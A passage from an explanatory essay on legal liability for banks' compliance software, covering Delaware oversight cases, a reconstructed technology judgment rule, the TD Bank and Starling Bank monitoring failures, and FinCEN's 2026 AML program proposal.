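Suppose a manager with a backlog raises the threshold and writes nothing down, and the directors hear only that alerts have halved. They have made no judgment about the threshold, and they have no report on missed cases to rely on. The Walmart case suggests that the lack of records would hurt them. The shareholders there had obtained company records before suing, and Walmart certified that it had produced everything required. Laster inferred at that early stage that a discussion had not taken place if it would normally have left a document and there was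 none.

Even these directors might well win. Boards do not approve every setting, and Allen recognized that employees far below the board make most of a company's decisions. If the bank otherwise had a working anti-money-laundering program and the board received regular reports on it, the silence about one threshold would suggest carelessness at worst. But if an internal auditor told the directors that the software was missing obvious laundering, and the bank had no record of any response, a court could infer that they had knowingly ignored the warning.

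Shareholders can recover money without winning at trial. *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the court emphasized that Walmart had not built the infrastructure to carry out the new opioid policies it had adopted. The case settled for $123 million, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm that represented one of the shareholders.

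### Elements of a technology judgment rule

These cases and proposals contain enough material to build the rule that Packin's title seems to promise. The version below is a reconstruction, which Packin did not propose and which is not the law in Delaware. Courts would presume that directors had acted properly in relying on compliance software, on these terms:

1. The presumption covers choosing, configuring and relying on software that the company uses to obey the law. It does not cover a decision to break the law, or software that the company built to deceive regulators.
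2. The directors or one of their committees knew what the software did, what it was likely to miss and who could change its settings. They did not have to understand its code.
3. Someone competent tested the software before the company relied on it and at regular intervals afterwards, and the tests included a sample of what it had not flagged.
4. A named person had the authority and the time to question the software's results and override them.
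5. The directors lose the presumption if they learn that the software may be failing and do not investigate and respond.

The testing requirement would partly answer the objection that a presumption would shelter opaque programs, since nobody could claim the presumption for an untested program. The fourth condition is the easiest to satisfy in form only, because automation bias, which Packin later studied, might lead the reviewer to approve everything. A court could ask how often the reviewer had overridden the software, although overrides might also be rare because the software was good.

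The rule would add little for Delaware directors. Caremark already protects a board that met all five conditions, since such a board would hardly be acting in bad faith. If a board skipped the tests, it would lose the presumption, but shareholders would still have to prove bad faith to win damages. At most, the rule would give boards clearer guidance and help courts dismiss weak suits sooner.

Lawmakers could strengthen the technology judgment rule by making directors liable whenever they failed to meet one of its conditions. But this would turn oversight into something close to a negligence standard, which Matera says Caremark was designed to avoid. It might also make directors reluctant to adopt software that works better than the clerks it replaces.

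The rule would be more useful to people whom Delaware's existing protections do not cover. It could give compliance officers a defense comparable to section 141(e), and in Australia it could help define an "independent assessment" of a program's output. It might matter most to the company, which regulators can penalize for defective monitoring even if its directors acted in good faith.

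## How regulators treat firms whose compliance software fails

A rule that protects a bank's directors does not reduce the fines that regulators impose on the bank. AmSouth's directors won in Stone v. Ritter, but the bank had already paid $50 million in penalties.

Shareholders sue over duties that directors owe to the company, while the Bank Secrecy Act, an American statute, makes the bank itself responsible for running an anti-money-laundering program. The reasons for deference are also weaker under the Act. Unlike shareholders, the victims of a drug ring that launders its money through the bank can't profit from the board's risk-taking or vote the board out. Without a legal requirement, a bank will tend to spend too little on catching launderers, since much of the benefit goes to other people.

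Regulators also have less to prove than shareholders, who usually need evidence of bad faith. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, can impose a civil penalty for a "willful" violation. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank states that willfulness includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, and that FinCEN need not show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal.

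### TD Bank

TD Bank, a Canadian-owned bank and the tenth-largest in the United States, installed monitoring software in 2008. It used the vendor's off-the-shelf "scenarios", the patterns that trigger an alert, without considering whether they suited its business. The software needed a code for each type of transaction it monitored, and TD's version lacked the codes for 98% of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries payroll deposits and automatic bill payments. TD also left out most checks. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

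Some of the transactions the software did monitor had little chance of triggering an alert. TD monitored Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with scenarios designed for wire transfers. One scenario raised an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days, but Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. TD's customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions from 2017 to 2023, and the bank expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

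The bank's AML staff knew about the ACH gap for more than a decade. In 2012 some of them proposed a scenario for monitoring domestic ACH transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 found that the bank was not actively monitoring these transfers. Later assessments wrongly reported that the software covered them, because nobody had tested which transactions it captured. Between 2017 and 2021 staff proposed six new scenarios, and the bank introduced none of them.

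Limits on spending explain much of this. Anti-money-laundering (AML) managers counted developing the program within a "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment. They approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if these would not increase the number of false alarms. A review of the cash machine scenarios found that adding every high-risk country would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%.

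A replacement system eventually showed how much the old one had missed. Between August 2023 and February 2024, TD executives saw the difference in at least four presentations, one of which put it at $220 billion of transactions a month. The executives did not add temporary controls or tell the bank's regulators. FinCEN found no evidence that the boards of the bank or its US parent were told about the monitoring gaps until late in the period, although the parent's board did know about understaffing and backlogs of alerts. Shareholders would therefore have struggled to use the gaps to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. FinCEN did not need to prove the directors' bad faith, because it could rely on what the bank's compliance managers had known for years.

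TD admitted the facts in its guilty plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account. It became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. TD also owed smaller penalties to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but these counted toward the other sums, so the total was a little over $3 billion. The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth, which may matter more to a large bank than a one-time fine.

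### Starling Bank

Starling, a British app-based bank, made a simpler mistake. Its software was supposed to check customers against Britain's list of people under financial sanctions. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting from July 2017 to January 2023 meant that the software checked individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 people out of 3,088, or about 1.3%. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

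Starling's software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months before the bank noticed. Nobody had seen this as a warning because the bank produced no reports on alert numbers. It also had no record of ever testing the screening. After correcting the setting, Starling rescreened its 3.5 million customers in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts.

Managers could have acted much earlier. In March 2021 the FCA told Starling in a letter that the bank was screening customers only against sanctions records for people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. The FCA also noted that Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge. The screening did not change for almost two more years. Judging by the letter, the narrow screening seems partly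 a choice, but the FCA calls it a misconfiguration in its notice and does not explain how the two accounts fit together.

The FCA classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent, which was enough to penalize Starling because FCA rules require a firm to take "reasonable care" to organize and control its affairs. The penalty of £28,959,426 also covered 54,359 accounts that Starling had opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The FCA's formula produced about £168 million, 15% of the relevant revenue. The FCA reduced this to £40 million to keep the penalty proportionate, took off 30% because Starling settled early, and added £959,426 to recover Starling's profit from the forbidden accounts, with interest. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologized.

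At both banks, someone could have found the gap by checking which transactions or names the software covered, which is much easier than understanding an algorithm. Packin's worry about opaque code is reasonable, but opaque code didn't cause the problems at these banks.

### New York's annual certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services requires some firms to test their monitoring and sanctions software from end to end, before and after they introduce it. The requirement is in Part 504 of its regulations, which took effect in 2017 and applies to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks and money transmitters, among others. It doesn't apply to TD's American bank, which has a national charter. The tests include, where relevant, how the software maps data and codes transactions. Firms must also document their alert thresholds and the assumptions behind them. By April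 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the system complies.

The certificate alone might not have helped at TD, because an officer who trusted the mistaken coverage assessments could have signed it honestly. The tests probably would have helped, since TD's main problem was missing transaction codes.

The department's first draft, in 2015, would have prohibited a firm from using a shortage of staff to review alerts as a reason to change its system. The final version dropped this prohibition, so a New York bank may consider its investigators' workload when it sets a threshold, as long as the system still meets the regulation's other requirements.

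### The 2018 promise about pilots

Part 504 adds to a firm's duties, but federal agencies have tried to reassure firms that experiment. In December 2018, FinCEN and four agencies that supervise banks and credit unions said in their *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* that a pilot program should not in itself bring criticism from supervisors, even if it fails.

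The agencies also promised that if a bank ran an AI pilot alongside its old software and discovered suspicious transactions that the old software had missed, they would not automatically assume the old software was deficient. They would assess it separately from the pilot's results.

The statement did not excuse a bank from meeting its legal obligations while it tested a new system, and supervisors could still find the old system inadequate on its own merits. The agencies wanted to encourage tests that compare an old system with a new one, but the statement would have done little to help TD, because its executives saw the results of such a test for months without acting on them.

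### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, comes closest to a technology judgment rule for firms, although it covers AML programs in general and software only as part of them. It distinguishes establishing a program from implementing it. To establish one, a firm needs controls reasonably designed for its risks, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer in the United States, and it must update the design as its risks change. To implement the program, the firm must carry out that design "in all material respects".

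The distinction between establishing a program and implementing it matters most for banks. Once a bank had properly established its program, regulators could take major action against it under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. Major action covers FinCEN's enforcement actions and formal supervisory demands for significant remedial work. The limit would not protect a bank with a badly designed program, and it would not affect criminal liability. Other agencies would have to follow the limit when using powers that FinCEN has delegated to them. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before most major supervisory actions.

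Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out that the proposal does not define "in all material respects". FinCEN gives examples of failures, including monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". TD's software would clearly count as such a failure, but it is harder to predict whether a bank's missing 5% of its wire transfers for a year would.

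Under the proposal, FinCEN's director would consider, among other factors, whether a bank's innovative work had produced "demonstrable outputs" showing that its program was effective. This would apply both when the director decides whether to act against a bank and when the director reviews another agency's plan to do so. Effective use of AI is one of the proposal's examples, so buying an AI system would not be enough without evidence that it worked.

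FinCEN also promises that firms which "responsibly experiment" with new technology will run no additional risk of major action "solely" because they used it. But regulators could still penalize a bank for missing a large volume of suspicious payments, even if an experiment caused the failure. The promise appears in the rule's preamble. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, says FinCEN put many of its expectations about innovation there rather than in the text of the rule, so their weight in enforcement is less certain.

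FinCEN says it does not contemplate "regulatory second-guessing" of a firm's reasonable decisions about risks and resources. This is the passage most like the business judgment rule, though it concerns staff and money and doesn't mention AI. Examiners would still check whether a sound risk assessment informed those decisions, much as a Delaware court asks whether directors informed themselves. The business judgment rule also protects many foolish decisions, while FinCEN would defer only to reasonable ones.

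The proposal was still not final in October 2026, the last time its status was clear. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a September notice for a webinar, advised banks on preparing "before a final rule is issued". On October 26, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals and reported that the Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule in July. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months after it issues the final rule, so banks could not rely on the new limits before late 2027.

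### Whether firms should get this protection

A bank whose examiners have accepted its old software takes a risk by testing something better, because the test may uncover years of missed cases. If the bank expects to be penalized for those cases, it may choose not to run the test. FinCEN quotes the Treasury Secretary's complaint that supervision has too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Commenters on an earlier version of the rule worried that examiners would penalize firms for moving resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones.

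These complaints are plausible, but they come from people who want lighter supervision, and they do not show how many banks have held back. At TD the obstacle was cost, and protecting experiments does little for a bank that won't pay for them. AML managers there called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless the bank absolutely needed them.

Critics can answer that protection would excuse weak tools, and that the timing is bad. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, and two other bodies have found the United States falling short against money laundering. These findings concern existing defenses, so they don't prove that FinCEN's proposal would make them worse.

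FinCEN has a good reply on large failures. It says it will not accept "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face, and a bank that ignores warnings about its monitoring would risk major action. The policy is not entirely new. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau would act on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". FinCEN imposed its record penalty on TD ten years later.

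The reply is weaker for failures that nobody has found yet. A serious failure can look like an isolated error until someone tests the software. Starling's failure, for example, was one wrong setting. FinCEN would still require independent testing, which helps, but it shares some of the industry's concerns that existing guidance on model risk is too burdensome for AML software and fits it poorly. If regulators relax that guidance, they should replace it with a simpler requirement that banks regularly sample what their software did not flag, like the testing condition in the reconstructed rule. Otherwise a bank could receive the protection without knowing whether it deserved it.

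### The bank that raised its threshold

Under FinCEN's proposal, the bank that halved its alerts would probably avoid major action if it had compared the thresholds, sampled the dropped alerts and recorded its reasons. FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect every illicit transaction. Examiners would want to see that the choice followed from the bank's risk assessment, so it would help if the dropped alerts came mostly from lower-risk customers. The bank would still have to report any suspicious transactions it found in the sample, because that duty is separate from the program rule, and the proposal limits only actions based on the rule.

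If a manager had raised the threshold to clear a backlog and written nothing down, the bank would resemble TD on a very small scale. An examiner would probably criticize the bank without seeking a penalty. Ignoring the criticism would be more dangerous, because FinCEN treats examiners' informal comments as warnings that a bank has to address. A bank chartered by New York would probably already be violating Part 504, which requires it to document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them.
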